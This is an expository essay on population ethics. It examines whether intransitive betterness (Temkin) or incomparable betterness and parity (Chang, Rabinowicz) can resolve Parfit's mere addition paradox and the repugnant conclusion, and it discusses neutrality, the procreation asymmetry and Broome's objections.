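# Intransitive and incomparable betterness as responses to population paradoxes

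## What are the population paradoxes, and which assumptions are in dispute?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Is it better if more people live, provided their lives are good? Is a small, very happy population better than a large, less happy one? Several plausible answers to such questions contradict one another, and philosophers call these conflicts population paradoxes. Most proposed solutions give up one of the answers. Two others question assumptions about the word "better". One questions whether A must be better than C if A is better than B and B is better than C. The other questions whether any two outcomes must be either equally good or one better than the other.

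"Better" here describes outcomes and means better all things considered. Calling one outcome better than another does not mean that anyone prefers it or that anyone acted rightly or wrongly. For example, as the British philosopher Derek Parfit notes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), it would have been better if the Lisbon earthquake had not occurred, although nobody did wrong in causing it.

A welfare level is a number for how well a whole life goes for the person who lives it. Level 0, following Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009), is a life exactly as good for the person as never existing. Lives above 0 are worth living, and lives below 0 are miserable, worse for the person than never existing. Readers who doubt that a life can be compared with nonexistence can take 0 to be a life neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. The exact numbers are a convenience,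 and Parfit thought that comparisons of welfare are rough even in principle.

A life at level 2 is good for the person who lives it. Most of what follows depends on the separate question of whether it also makes the world better.

### The mere addition paradox

Parfit defines mere addition as a case where one of two outcomes contains extra people who have lives worth living, who affect nobody else, and whose existence involves no social injustice. His example is the world before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, with and without people in the Americas. He used populations of billions, but small numbers are enough.

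| Outcome | Who exists | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 people at 10 | 20 | 10 |
| A+ | the same 2 at 10, and 2 more at 3 | 26 | 6.5 |
| B | the 4 people of A+, all at 8 | 32 | 8 |

Most people, according to Parfit (1996), in *Acts and Outcomes*, would believe three things about these outcomes:

1. B is worse than A.
2. A+ is not worse than A.
3. B is better than A+.

They cannot all be true if "better than" is transitive. By (1), A is better than B. By (3), B is better than A+. So A is better than A+, which contradicts (2).

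Someone might reject (2) and think A+ is worse than A because average welfare drops from 10 to 6.5. Parfit replies that the average is the wrong thing to look at. If lowering it were bad in itself, the case for having a child today would depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which can hardly be relevant. The happier they were, the higher the average the child would have to match.

Inequality is a stronger objection to A+, because two people in it are worse off than the others through no fault of their own. In 1984 Parfit answered that inequality does not make an outcome worse when it arises only through mere addition. He withdrew this answer in 1996, conceding that the badness of inequality should not depend on how it came about. But he still found it very hard to say that it would have been better if the two extra people had never lived.

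The case for (3) is stronger. In the move from A+ to B, the worse-off pair gain 5 each and the better-off pair lose 2 each. The total and the average both go up, and the inequality disappears. Anyone who rejects (3) has to hold that losses to the best-off matter more than larger gains to people below them. Parfit calls this the Elitist View, and thinks few of us would accept it in the actual world.

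A reader may suspect a trick, because the extra people are added on the understanding that nobody else will suffer, and then the original pair lose 2 each. Parfit responds by moving the case into the past. He supposes that A+ was how things stood in the ninth century and that it never turned into B. We can still ask whether A would have been better than A+, and whether a change from A+ to B would have been an improvement. What later happened to the original pair doesn't affect the first question.

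Another suspicion is that A+ becomes worse than A once B is also available. Something like this is plausible for choices. A woman who can either have a child with a mild disability or have no child may permissibly do either. But if she could also have the same child without the disability, it seems wrong to have the child with the disability, though having no child is still permissible. David Boonin-Vail used this kind of dependence on the available options to dissolve a version of the paradox about which choices are better. Parfit accepted the dependence for choices but denied that it settles the paradox about outcomes, since a defender of (1) still has to explain how B can be worse than A.

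### From mere addition to the repugnant conclusion

One might give up (1) and say that B is not so bad, since levels 10 and 8 are close. This is harder to accept when the step is repeated. Starting from B, we can add four people at 2.4, then level all eight to 6.4. Each round doubles the population and lowers the common level by a fifth. Counting the step that led to B, there are 4,096 people at about 0.86 after eleven rounds, and over four million at about 0.09 after twenty-one.

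If every round is an improvement, transitivity implies that the last population is better than the first. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion, that for any large population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. He called the final population Z and asked readers to imagine its lives as drab, rather than as mixtures of ecstasy and agony that nearly cancel out.

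Shorter arguments also lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. The view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare implies it directly, just as the greatest mass of milk might be found in a heap of bottles each holding a single drop. Another argument skips the mere additions and goes straight from A to B to C, each time trading a little quality for a lot of quantity. Ruth Chang examines this version in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*.

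The argument from mere addition has a gap. People who think that extra good lives make the world better will say that A+ is better than A, and they will find it hard to avoid concluding that Z is better than A. But belief (2) was only that A+ is *not worse* than A. Together with (3), this implies only that B is not worse than A. To conclude that B is better, one has to assume that whatever is not worse is at least as good, and Parfit thought this natural assumption mistaken here.

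### Neutrality and the asymmetry

Many people would express (2) by saying that adding the extra pair is neither good nor bad. The best-known expression of this thought is in a 1973 article by Jan Narveson, who wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Narveson later described his early work as a point about utilitarianism, that it commits one to making people happy but not to making happy people.

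John Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, named the thought the intuition of neutrality and stated it more exactly. If an extra person's welfare falls within a certain range, which Broome calls the neutral range, a world with that person is neither better nor worse than the same world without them. In the examples here, the neutral range runs from 0 to 4. Broome allows that it may have no upper end, and Rabinowicz argues that its lower end should not fall below 0, since a life that is bad for the person living it makes the world worse.

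Ordinary policy reflects how deeply people hold the intuition. When a government estimates the value of safer roads, it counts the years of life saved but not the welfare of the children and grandchildren the survivors will have, though these descendants may far outnumber the survivors. Broome argues that scarce resources cannot explain the omission, because the survivors use resources too and everybody favours saving them. He finds the intuition attractive but ultimately rejects it, at least as a claim about goodness.

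Parfit introduces a related idea, the procreation asymmetry, with two cases. In one, a woman knows that any child she has will live for a few years in pain that nobody can wholly relieve. In the other, a couple could have a child whose life would be well worth living, and their other reasons for and against having the child are evenly matched. Many people believe that it would be wrong to have the first child, and that the couple have no moral reason to have the second. Jeff McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, called this "the Asymmetry". He described it as the view that there is a strong moral reason against creating a life that would be miserable, but at most a relatively weak reason to create a life because it would be worth living.

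Neither neutrality nor the asymmetry implies the other, though they are easily confused. Neutrality about lives between 0 and 4 leaves open how to treat lives below 0, whereas the asymmetry requires that the badness of such lives count against creating them. Someone who accepts a neutral range that stops at 4 can also say that adding a life at 9 makes the world better, which a defender of the asymmetry who states it in terms of value must deny.

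Neutrality and the asymmetry can also differ in subject. Neutrality in Broome's sense is about the value of outcomes, whereas McMahan and Johann Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, put the asymmetry in terms of reasons for action. Others state the asymmetry as a claim about value. In the version that Pummer rejects in *Adding Happy People*, it is bad to add miserable people and not good to add happy ones. The difference matters because a couple might have no duty to create a happy child even if the world would be better for it.

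The two halves of the asymmetry are harder to reconcile than they seem. Narveson maintained that causing people to exist can neither benefit nor harm them. If so, the happiness of a possible child gives nobody a reason to create it. But then, as McMahan pointed out, the misery of a possible child gives nobody a reason to refrain, which contradicts the other half of the asymmetry.

### Why neutral cannot mean equally good

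"Neither better nor worse" cannot be understood as "equally good", although that is the obvious reading. A small case, close to one that Rabinowicz uses, shows this.

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Cain | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| Cain at 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Cain at 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Levels 1 and 3 both lie in the neutral range. Suppose that adding a person at a neutral level leaves the world exactly as good as before. Then the world with Cain at 1 and the world with Cain at 3 are each equal to the world without Cain. Two things equal to a third are equal to each other, so the two worlds with Cain are equally good. But the world with Cain at 3 is better, because the same people exist in both worlds and it is better for Cain and worse for nobody.

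If neutrality were equality, then, there could be at most one neutral level, and the intuition was that there are many. The relation "neither better nor worse" avoids the problem because it is not transitive. Both worlds with Cain can stand in that relation to the world without him while one of them is better than the other. (The proof does assume that "equally good" is transitive, so a philosopher prepared to give that up could resist it.)

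Raising Cain's welfare from 1 to 3 improves the world he is in but does not make it better than the world without him. The small-improvement test generalizes this pattern. If a slight improvement to X does not make it better than Y, then X and Y were not equally good, because any improvement to one of two equally good things makes it better than the other.

Parfit applies the test to a literary prize. A novelist and a poet are competing, and neither seems the worse candidate. A second poet is slightly better than the first. If the novelist and the first poet were exactly equal, the second poet would have to be better than the novelist. This does not follow when the first two are merely not worse than each other. Parfit says the same of an improved version of A+ in which the extra people are somewhat better off. It is better than A+, but both are merely not worse than A.

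The test rules out only equality. One candidate may be better even though the judges cannot tell which. Parfit finds this hard to believe of Proust and Keats, because it would require a precise fact about which was the greater writer, or that they were exactly as great as each other. "Better" may instead be vague, with this case on its border. Or it may be that neither candidate is better and they are not equal either.

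### Terms for the gaps

Logicians usually start from one relation, "at least as good as", and define the others from it. Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, do so in encoding the mere addition paradox for a computer proof assistant. X is better than Y when X is at least as good as Y and Y is not at least as good as X. They are equally good when each is at least as good as the other. Two properties can then be stated exactly:

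- Transitivity: if X is better than Y, then X is also better than anything that Y is better than. (Parent and Benzmüller call this "quasi-transitivity", and keep the plain word for the stronger condition that "at least as good as" is transitive.)
- Completeness: for any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good.

If completeness fails, there are two outcomes that are not equally good even though neither is better. This report follows Broome and Rabinowicz in calling such outcomes *incommensurate*. Broome's example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying in France with a mother who desperately needed him and leaving to join the Free French Forces. The values at stake are so different that plausibly nobody could weigh them precisely.

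Calling two things incommensurate only describes how they are not related. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) asks whether some positive relation might still hold between them. A positive relation, such as "better than", describes how two things do compare, while "not worse than" is negative. Things are *incomparable* when no positive relation holds between them. Chang proposes a fourth positive relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls *parity*. If she is right, incommensurate things may be on a par and therefore comparable.

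Authors use these words differently, which causes much confusion. Many use "incomparable" for everything called incommensurate here. Chang reserves "incommensurable" for things that lack a common numerical scale, which may still be comparable. Rabinowicz defines parity in terms of attitudes, so that two things are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one. Chang instead treats parity as a fourth relation alongside the familiar three. On her reading, Parfit's similar-sounding "rough comparability" adds no fourth relation but lets each of the three hold precisely or roughly.

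### The two moves

The first response is to deny transitivity. One can then keep all three beliefs about A, A+ and B: A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A is not better than A+. Larry Temkin, the best-known advocate of this response, once concluded outright that "all things considered better than" is not transitive. But *Rethinking the Good* (Temkin 2014) presents his arguments as impossibility results, in which transitivity is one of several attractive premises, at least one of which must be rejected.

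The second move keeps transitivity and denies completeness. It cannot save all three beliefs, because they contradict one another given transitivity alone. If A+ is not worse than A, and B is better than A+, then B is not worse than A, so (1) has to be abandoned. But without completeness, it does not follow that B is *better* than A, and the argument reached Z by repeating that inference.

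## Must many small improvements lead to the repugnant conclusion?

Denying completeness stops the argument from mere addition because that argument infers "better" from "not worse". A spectrum argument avoids this inference by repeatedly trading a little quality of life for many more lives, with each trade looking like an outright improvement. In *Sources of Transitivity*, Muñoz sets one out with a hundred worlds, no two of which share any members.

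| World | Number of people | Quality of each life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 |
| 2 | 1 trillion | 99 |
| 3 | 10 trillion | 98 |
| ... | ... | ... |
| 100 | a 1 followed by 110 zeros | 1 |

World 2 has ten times as many people as World 1, and their lives are only one point less good, so it seems better. World 3 seems better than World 2 for the same reason, and so on down the table. If "better than" is transitive, World 100 is better than World 1. But lives in World 100 are barely worth living, and World 1 seems better than World 100. To keep transitivity and avoid the repugnant conclusion, one has to find a step that is not an improvement.

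### From torture to mosquito bites

Temkin often presents the argument with pain instead of populations. He first asks audiences whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain for a certain time or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone chooses the shorter, more intense pain. He then asks them to choose between two very long lives. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, which has no lasting effects and which a pill later wipes from memory. The other has sixteen bites a month and no torture. Nearly everyone chooses the life with sixteen bites, however long the lives last.

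These answers conflict if betterness is transitive. We can start with the tortured life and make the pain slightly milder and much longer at each step. The answer to the first question implies that every step makes the life worse. So the final life, whose extra pain amounts to one mosquito bite a month, should be worse than the life with torture. But the answer to the second question implies that it is much better.

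Stuart Rachels devised the first argument of this kind in an undergraduate thesis at Oxford in 1993. Temkin's 1987 article on the mere addition paradox had started Rachels thinking about intransitivity, and Temkin says the basic structure of his own spectrum arguments still owes a great deal to Rachels.

At one lecture, about forty people agreed unanimously on the first question, and all but one agreed on the second. Temkin estimates that over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked over the years gave the same answers. Such polling can show that the judgements are common among people who come to his lectures, but not that they are true. If transitivity holds, nearly all these people are wrong about something. The two questions also didn't take anyone through the whole sequence, and the first specified no particular intensity or duration. Temkin sees this as a sign of how general the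 judgement is, but people can endorse a general rule and still reject one of its applications.

Voorhoeve (2013) complains in *Vaulting Intuition* that Temkin neither fully describes a sequence nor gives proper evidence of how people respond to one. The only relevant study Voorhoeve knew of, by Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, concerned trade-offs between different people, and only a minority of its respondents gave the combination of answers that Temkin considers normal.

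Another problem is how long the episodes become. If the pain starts at an intensity of 597, drops by one unit at a time and doubles in duration at each step, the last episode outlasts the universe. Temkin suggests that seven steps might be enough to get from one year of torture to 128 years of mosquito-bite discomfort. Voorhoeve replies that Temkin gives no reason to think seven *small* steps could reduce the pain that much.

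Voorhoeve thinks psychology can explain the conflicting answers. When two options are similar in one respect and differ in another, people tend to focus on the second and give the first too little weight. Neighbouring episodes are similar in intensity, so people give too much weight to duration. When they compare torture with a mosquito bite, they focus on the contrast in intensity. Temkin responds by asking whether Voorhoeve would really choose four years of pain at intensity 596 over two years at 597. This is a good reply when the steps are so small, but it is less convincing for a sequence short enough to fit into a human life, where the steps have to be bigger and a mistake about one of them is easier to imagine.

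Comparing populations doesn't require imagining impossibly long lives, but the psychological doubts still apply. Neighbouring worlds in Muñoz's table differ little in quality of life but greatly in number of people, and Voorhoeve cites research showing that people undervalue saving large numbers from harm. These findings give some reason to distrust the set of judgements as a whole, but they don't show which one to drop. A person could respond by accepting that World 100 is better than World 1.

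### When the standard depends on the comparison

Temkin thinks people compare pains in two ways. When comparing neighbouring episodes, they roughly multiply intensity by duration. When comparing the first and last episodes, they instead ask how badly each pain would damage a life. He states these attitudes as two principles. The First Standard View is that trade-offs between quality and number are sometimes desirable. The Second Standard View is that such trade-offs are sometimes undesirable, even when vast numbers are at stake.

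He argues that whether the two principles can both be true depends on what makes an outcome good. According to the *internal aspects view*, the goodness of an outcome depends only on its own features. Each outcome can then have a score, at least in principle, and the better of two outcomes is the one with the higher score. Transitivity follows, because if one score is higher than a second and the second is higher than a third, the first is higher than the third.

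On the essentially comparative view, the factors that matter in judging an outcome can depend on what it is compared with. World 2 may then be better than World 1 because the number of people matters in that comparison, even though World 1 may be better than World 100 because the number of people matters little when comparing those two. Temkin thinks many popular ideals work like this, including the narrow person-affecting view, on which we judge outcomes by how they affect particular people.

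Temkin now defends an impossibility result, on which transitivity and the two Standard Views cannot all be true. He thinks giving up any of them has deeply implausible implications. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who lets one drop, can't bear to lose it, and grabs it by letting go of another.

### Is transitivity part of the meaning of "better"?

According to Temkin, John Broome holds that "better than" is transitive because of what it means. Temkin grants that people may use the words that way, but he thinks another sense matters more. In this sense, A is better than B if there is most reason, from an impartial perspective, to rank A above B in light of everything relevant to comparing those two. Whether this relation is transitive depends on which factors are relevant to each comparison, and the meaning of a word can't settle that.

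Richard Kraut, in a review of Temkin's book, contrasts transitivity with the principle that if A is better than B, all things considered, then B is not better than A. This principle is hard to doubt, because both claims concern the same pair and so draw on the same standards. Transitivity involves three pairs, and the standards might differ from one pair to another. Kraut suspects that people think transitivity is equally secure because they overlook this difference.

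Chang replies that even if a relation of the kind Temkin describes exists, the puzzle remains for the familiar "better than", which she takes to be transitive. This seems right, but it also limits how much Broome's claim can help. If transitivity is true by definition, at least one judgement about the sequence is false, but we can't tell from the definition which one.

### Can comparative value be transitive?

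Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that Temkin's conclusion wouldn't follow even if value were essentially comparative. Suppose that which outcome is better depends on which outcomes are available. Temkin's judgements about mere addition then concern three different situations:

- When only A and B are available, A is better than B.
- When only B and A+ are available, B is better than A+.
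- When only A+ and A are available, A+ is at least as good as A.

No single set of options contains a violation of transitivity. To get one, Temkin has to require that betterness be transitive *across* sets of options.

He has a reason to want this. A person choosing among seven cars can compare them two at a time, drop the loser each time, and finish after six comparisons. This works only if a car that loses to a rival is never better than another car that beats that rival. Handfield answers that if we demand this of transitivity, we should also demand it of the principle that two outcomes can't each be better than the other. That principle may fail too. When all three outcomes are available, B might be the best because it has the highest total welfare. B would then be better than A, though A is better than B when they are the only options.

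Voorhoeve reaches a similar result by describing outcomes in more detail. He suggests that saving billions of people from a very slight impairment when a life was also at stake is a different outcome from saving them when no life was at stake. Temkin objects that transitivity then loses its main use, which is to let us find the best option by comparing fixed alternatives in pairs. For Voorhoeve, its main use is to prevent cases where every option is worse than some other, and transitivity within each set of options is enough for that.

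Handfield concludes that if value is essentially comparative, we probably have to accept either intransitivity or incommensurate outcomes. He recommends accepting incommensurate outcomes, partly because many philosophers already do.

### Can fixed features produce a cycle?

Temkin traces intransitivity to shifting standards. Persson (2014), in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, argues that an outcome's own features could produce it too. If X differs slightly from Y, and Y slightly from Z, in the features that make them good, each difference may be too small to affect value, but the two together might be enough to affect it. X and Y would then be equally good, and so would Y and Z, but not X and Z. Persson takes this to imply that "better than" isn't transitive either.

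In *Reply to Persson*, Temkin (2014) objects that if Y's value depends only on Y, it is the same in both comparisons, so it cannot equal both X's value and Z's if those differ. He says he would welcome Persson's conclusion, because it would strengthen the case against transitivity, but complains that nobody has given "even the broadest sketch" of how value could depend on internal features without fitting on a numerical scale.

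Muñoz gives each world in the table two fixed scores, one for average welfare and one for total welfare. If two worlds differ by less than 99 points in average welfare, the one with the higher total is better. Otherwise, the one with the higher average is better. World 100 is then better than World 50, which is better than World 1, which is better than World 100. Betterness is therefore intransitive even though each world's scores stay the same in every comparison. So Temkin's derivation of transitivity must assume both that value is internal and that all the values fit on one scale.

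The rule proves that such cycles are possible, but it is not a very attractive account of populations, and Muñoz calls it simplistic. World 2 is only 98 points above World 100, so the rule makes World 100 better, even though World 2 has a trillion excellent lives and World 100 has a vast number of lives barely worth living. A lower threshold would protect more of the worlds near the top of the table from this result, but any threshold would produce a similar jump.

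### Breaking the chain with parity

Chang keeps transitivity but denies that every step is an improvement. She argues that somewhere in the sequence there is a zone in which each world is on a par with the one before it rather than better. Transitivity therefore doesn't imply that the last world is better than the first.

Her example describes each world by its quality of life and number of people, where the quality figures are only labels. Lowering the quality slightly in (100, 1,000) gives (99, 1,000), which is worse. How many extra people would make up for the loss?

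| World | If only better, worse and equal exist | If parity also exists |
|---|---|---|
| (99, 1,000) | worse than (100, 1,000) | worse than (100, 1,000) |
| (99, 1,500) | suppose it is equally good | on a par |
| (99, 1,501) | better | on a par |

If 500 extra people make the larger world exactly as good as the smaller one, one more makes it better, and the sequence can continue to the repugnant conclusion. Chang denies that any number makes the two exactly equal. In her view, the extra people do compensate for the lost quality, but by changing the larger world from worse than the smaller one to on a par with it.

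Chang considers this the main advantage of her solution. People who find the steps plausible feel that a large gain in numbers can compensate for a small loss in quality, and parity accommodates this intuition without making each step an improvement. But the advantage depends on what compensation means. Chang counts a loss as compensated when the new world is comparable to the old one and not worse. Someone who intuitively finds World 2 *better* than World 1 will have to give up the same intuition about some later step.

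Chang agrees that the chain would break if neighbouring worlds were incomparable, but thinks they are too similar for that. For example, (60, 10 million) and (59, 15 million) are neighbours, and (60, 15 million) lies between them. This middle world is better than (60, 10 million), because it has more people at the same quality, and it differs only slightly in quality from (59, 15 million). Chang's principle is that a small difference in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable. On this principle, (59, 15 million) must also be comparable with (60, 10 million). The principle is plausible, but accepting it means trusting a judgement about small differences when the argument is about where such judgements go wrong.

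Chang also rejects the suggestion that it is indeterminate whether a neighbouring world is better. If it is indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald, we may classify him arbitrarily when we have to. But we can argue about whether 5 million extra lives make up for a slight loss of quality, and a coin toss wouldn't settle the question. Some defenders of indeterminacy reply that a coin toss seems inadequate only because so much is at stake. Chang answers with the example of a poetry prize at a junior high school, where little is at stake but a coin toss still wouldn't settle which poem is better.

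Parfit's last solution was closer to Chang's. He proposed that at some point in the sequence, a world is better than *any* number of lives of much lower quality, which philosophers call lexical superiority. To avoid a sudden drop, he placed a series of worlds after it, each "imprecisely" as good as the one before. Chang objects that if being imprecisely as good is a kind of equality, adding enough people should make each of these worlds better than the one before. The drop then reappears at the end of the series.

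She also argues that a sequence of apparent improvements can end in a worse population even without lexical superiority. Suppose we start with 1,000 people with upper-class lives, and each step adds one person and slightly lowers everyone's quality of life. After fifty steps there are 1,050 people with lower-class lives, which seems worse than the original 1,000. But enough lower-class lives might well be better than the original population, so lexical superiority does not explain why the final population seems worse.

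### Can parity survive any number of extra lives?

Chang reports a proof by Handfield that one pair of worlds on a par is not enough. Suppose that A is better than Z, that P and its successor Q are on a par, and that every other step is an improvement. The steps leading to P make P better than A, and the steps after Q make Z better than Q. Since A is better than Z, it follows by transitivity that P is better than Q, which contradicts the assumption that they are on a par. So there must be at least two breaks in the sequence of improvements, which is one reason Chang speaks of a zone.

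Handfield and Rabinowicz raise a more difficult problem, which is that parity stops the argument only if it persists however many people one adds. Suppose (60, 10 million) and (59, 15 million) are on a par, but a billion people at quality 59 would be better than 10 million at 60. Then anyone constructing the sequence can use a billion instead of 15 million, and the step is an improvement again. Ordinary parity often doesn't persist in this way. For example, two careers may be on a par, but a large enough raise can make one of them better.

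Chang accepts that parity has to persist, and explains how it could. Values, she says, have "neighbourhoods", distinct ways of being significant that needn't form a ranking. "Extremely large numbers of lower-class lives" might be one and "vast numbers of lives at subsistence" another. If these neighbourhoods are on a par, so is every world in one with every world in the other. Adding more subsistence lives doesn't move a world out of its neighbourhood, even if there are a googol of them (a 1 followed by 100 zeros). Past a certain threshold, the neighbourhood "swamps" the value of further numbers. (Rabinowicz explains persistence differently, by preferences that remain permissible however many lives one adds.)

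Chang's example of swamping compares sixty-five years of excruciating torture with seventy years of slightly milder torture. Either would leave a person a shell, and she concludes that the longer ordeal is not worse and that the two are on a par. But she also says that once pain has debilitated someone for life, more of it doesn't make the experience worse. This would apply to five further years of the *same* torture, and surely the victim has reason to want to be spared them.

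The implication for populations is also hard to accept. Chang says that a billion people living at subsistence are on a par with a billion and one hundred thousand. The extra lives are worth living and, in her view, add value, but they don't make the world better, and neither would any larger number of them. Elsewhere, as in the argument against incomparability, she treats more lives of the same quality as an improvement. That argument can still work after the change, since it only requires the middle world to be comparable with its neighbours. But the value of new lives now depends on how many other people there are. The same hundred thousand might improve a small world and leave a large one on a par with what it was. Parfit objected that averages make the case for having a child depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, and swamping seems to raise a similar problem by making it depend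 on how many ancient Egyptians there were.

There is an abrupt change at the border between neighbourhoods too. After one small drop in quality, adding people can no longer make a world better than its predecessor, however many are added. Chang allows that the border may be vague. The change is also milder than in a lexical view, because the larger population across the border is on a par with the smaller one rather than worse. Still, she has to accept that at some point no number of extra people, all with lives worth living, could more than make up for a very slight loss of quality.

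## Can adding happy people be neutral while adding miserable people is bad?

Spectrum arguments need a long sequence of populations, but three outcomes are enough to make betterness intransitive if an outcome's value depends on how it affects particular people. Temkin shows this with the *narrow person-affecting view*, which separates people who will exist whatever we choose from people whose existence depends on our choice. On this view, we should want the first group to be as well off as possible and ignore the second group, except to avoid harming them. Creating someone harms them only if they would be better off in another available outcome. The size of the harm is the difference between their welfare and their welfare in the available outcome that is best for them.

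Temkin imagines a planet of 10 billion people who could bring a second group of 10 billion into existence.

| Outcome | Original group | New group |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1000 | does not exist |
| IV | 1100 | 800 |
| V | 800 | 1100 |

Starting from I and comparing the outcomes in pairs, the view gives these results:

- IV is better than I. The original group gains 100, and the new people are not harmed, because they don't exist in I.
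- I is better than V. The original group would lose 200, and the happiness of the new group doesn't make up for it.
- IV and V are equally good. The new people exist in both, so they count as much as the original people, and the two groups only swap levels.

If betterness were transitive, IV would have to be better than V.

Handfield's point about sets of options applies here too. When all three outcomes are available, the new people in outcome IV are harmed by 300, because they could have had 1100. If that harm counts as much as a loss to the original group, it outweighs the original group's gain of 100, and outcome I is now better than outcome IV. The ranking within this set is transitive.

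On this view, a great deal also depends on who the new people are. If V contained a different new group, also at 1100, then nobody in either new group could have been better off, and IV would be better than V. This is hard to accept in what Parfit called the Non-Identity Problem. Suppose a couple can have a child now who would live at 3, or wait and have a different child who would live at 9. Neither child would be harmed by being born, so the view gives the couple no reason to wait. Temkin concedes that the view is implausible in such cases, and in *Rethinking the Good* he qualifies it and limits its scope, but he thinks it is relevant to many other comparisons.

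As stated, the view supports only half of the procreation asymmetry. Like Narveson's claim that creating people cannot harm them, it gives no reason against creating a miserable child. If the only options are no child and a child at −5, the child is not better off in either outcome, so on this view creating it does no harm. *Narrowly Person-Affecting Axiology* describes a similar result for a strict person-affecting principle. If existing is neither better nor worse for a person than not existing, the principle implies that adding someone never makes the world better or worse.

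Temkin does not seem to want this implication, since in another example he counts twenty extra people with lives below 0 against an outcome. One repair would be to count a life below 0 as a harm to the person who lives it, with nonexistence as the better alternative. A life at −5 is then a harm of 5. A life at 5 is no harm, and failing to create it harms nobody, because nobody exists to be harmed. This gives both halves of the asymmetry, but it compares a life with nonexistence only when the life is bad, and someone who doubts the asymmetry will want a reason for that restriction.

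Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, also makes neutrality depend on the alternatives. Adding people is neutral only if no other outcome is better for them. If Cain could have lived at welfare level 3, adding him at level 1 is not neutral. Roberts allows that this restriction can be relaxed, but thinks Broome's argument shows that neutrality needs some restriction of this kind.

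### Permissible preferences

Rabinowicz keeps transitivity and explains value in terms of the preferences people ought to have. X is better than Y if we are required to prefer X, they are equally good if we are required to be indifferent, and they are on a par if we may prefer either.

To apply this to populations, he uses a theory he calls *neutral-range utilitarianism*. Each person may choose any level *w* in the neutral range as a benchmark. They then score each world by adding up how far everyone in it is above or below the benchmark:

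score = sum of (welfare − *w*) for everyone who exists in that world

One world is better than another only if it scores higher for every benchmark *w* in the range. Each benchmark produces a transitive ranking, so betterness is also transitive.

Adding Cain at 3 changes the score by 3 − *w*, which is a gain if *w* is below 3 and a loss if it is above 3. It is permissible to prefer either the world with him or the world without him, so the two worlds are on a par. The method also applies when his existence makes Eve worse off.

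| World | Adam | Eve | Cain | Score | *w* = 1 | *w* = 2 | *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Cain | 3 | 4 | does not exist | 7 − 2*w* | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| With Cain, at a cost to Eve | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 − 3*w* | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The world without Cain ranks higher when *w* is above 2 and lower when *w* is below 2, so these worlds are on a par too.

The mathematics comes from a theory that Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson published in 1996. Economists still work on this family of theories, and *The structure of critical sets*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, is one example. Rabinowicz adds the interpretation of the rankings as preferences that people may have.

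### Is there a reason for the incommensurateness?

Broome objects that it is ad hoc to call two worlds incommensurate when they differ only by one extra life. Sartre's student is torn between very different values, but here there seems to be only one kind of value, and one world has more of it. Rabinowicz answers that the range of permissible benchmarks explains the incommensurateness without a clash of values. He thinks it would be dogmatic to require everyone to have the same threshold for wanting another person to exist.

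This answer doesn't go very deep. In his analysis, being on a par means that opposite preferences are permissible, so we still need to know why. The economist Qizilbash, in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, suggests that it may be because comparisons are more complex when someone exists in only one of the worlds. Parity can also occur when only one value is at stake. For example, we may value an excellent French meal and an excellent Italian meal only for pleasure, though neither is better and they are not exactly equal.

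Broome replied to Rabinowicz in 2009 that opposite preferences are permissible in matters of taste, but that permitting them in moral matters is implausible. Qizilbash responds that public morality may not require any particular preference about whether an extra person exists. Qizilbash's claim is close to what many people believe about having children, but it hardly supports neutrality independently, because Broome was asking whether that belief is right.

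Another of Broome's objections concerns vagueness. Suppose it is vague whether level 4 is inside the neutral range, while level 2 clearly is. Then it is indeterminate whether adding Cain at 4 makes the world better. But it determinately doesn't make the world worse, because adding him at 2 wouldn't, and 4 is better for him than 2. Broome holds that if it is indeterminate whether X is better than Y, it must also be indeterminate whether Y is better than X. He concludes that if the range has a vague boundary, no level is determinately inside it. His own theory has one neutral level, and it is vague which level that is.

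Erik Carlson found a counterexample to the symmetry principle. Suppose two philosophers are equally good except that one has rhetorical skills the other lacks, and it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill is part of being a good philosopher. It is then indeterminate whether the skilled speaker is the better philosopher, but the other one definitely isn't better. Rabinowicz points out that mere addition has the same structure, because the two worlds differ in one feature and the only question is whether it counts in favour of the world that has it. This seems a good reply, and he reports that Broome recognised the strength of Carlson's criticism.

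### Greedy neutrality

The objection Broome considers his most serious concerns the combination of Eve's loss and Cain's existence. Her loss is bad and his existence is neutral, so the combination should be bad. But neutral-range utilitarianism implies that it makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome calls this kind of neutrality *greedy* because it swallows up Eve's loss.

Rabinowicz thinks the objection confuses two meanings of "neutral". If adding Cain left the world exactly as good as before, then adding him and harming Eve would be bad overall. But on Rabinowicz's view, the world with Cain is not better, worse or equally good. Neutrality in this sense gives no reason to expect that neutral additions can never offset a loss. Qizilbash similarly argues that the core intuition doesn't cover additions that affect existing people, and reports that Johann Frick, in *On the survival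 of humanity* (2017), gives reasons to reject the stronger principle.

This reply is correct about the strict content of the intuition. But Broome can answer that people found neutrality attractive because they thought they could leave new people out of the calculation.

Greediness is hard to avoid if betterness is transitive. Suppose the world without Cain were better than the world where all three live at 3. The world where all three live at 3 is better than one with Adam at 3, Eve at 4 and Cain at 1, because its total welfare is higher and more equally distributed. By transitivity, the world without Cain would then be better than the world with Cain at 1, so 1 would not be a neutral level. The narrow person-affecting view avoids greediness because, on that view, the happiness of the new people in V does nothing to offset the original group's loss, but this is also why the view is intransitive.

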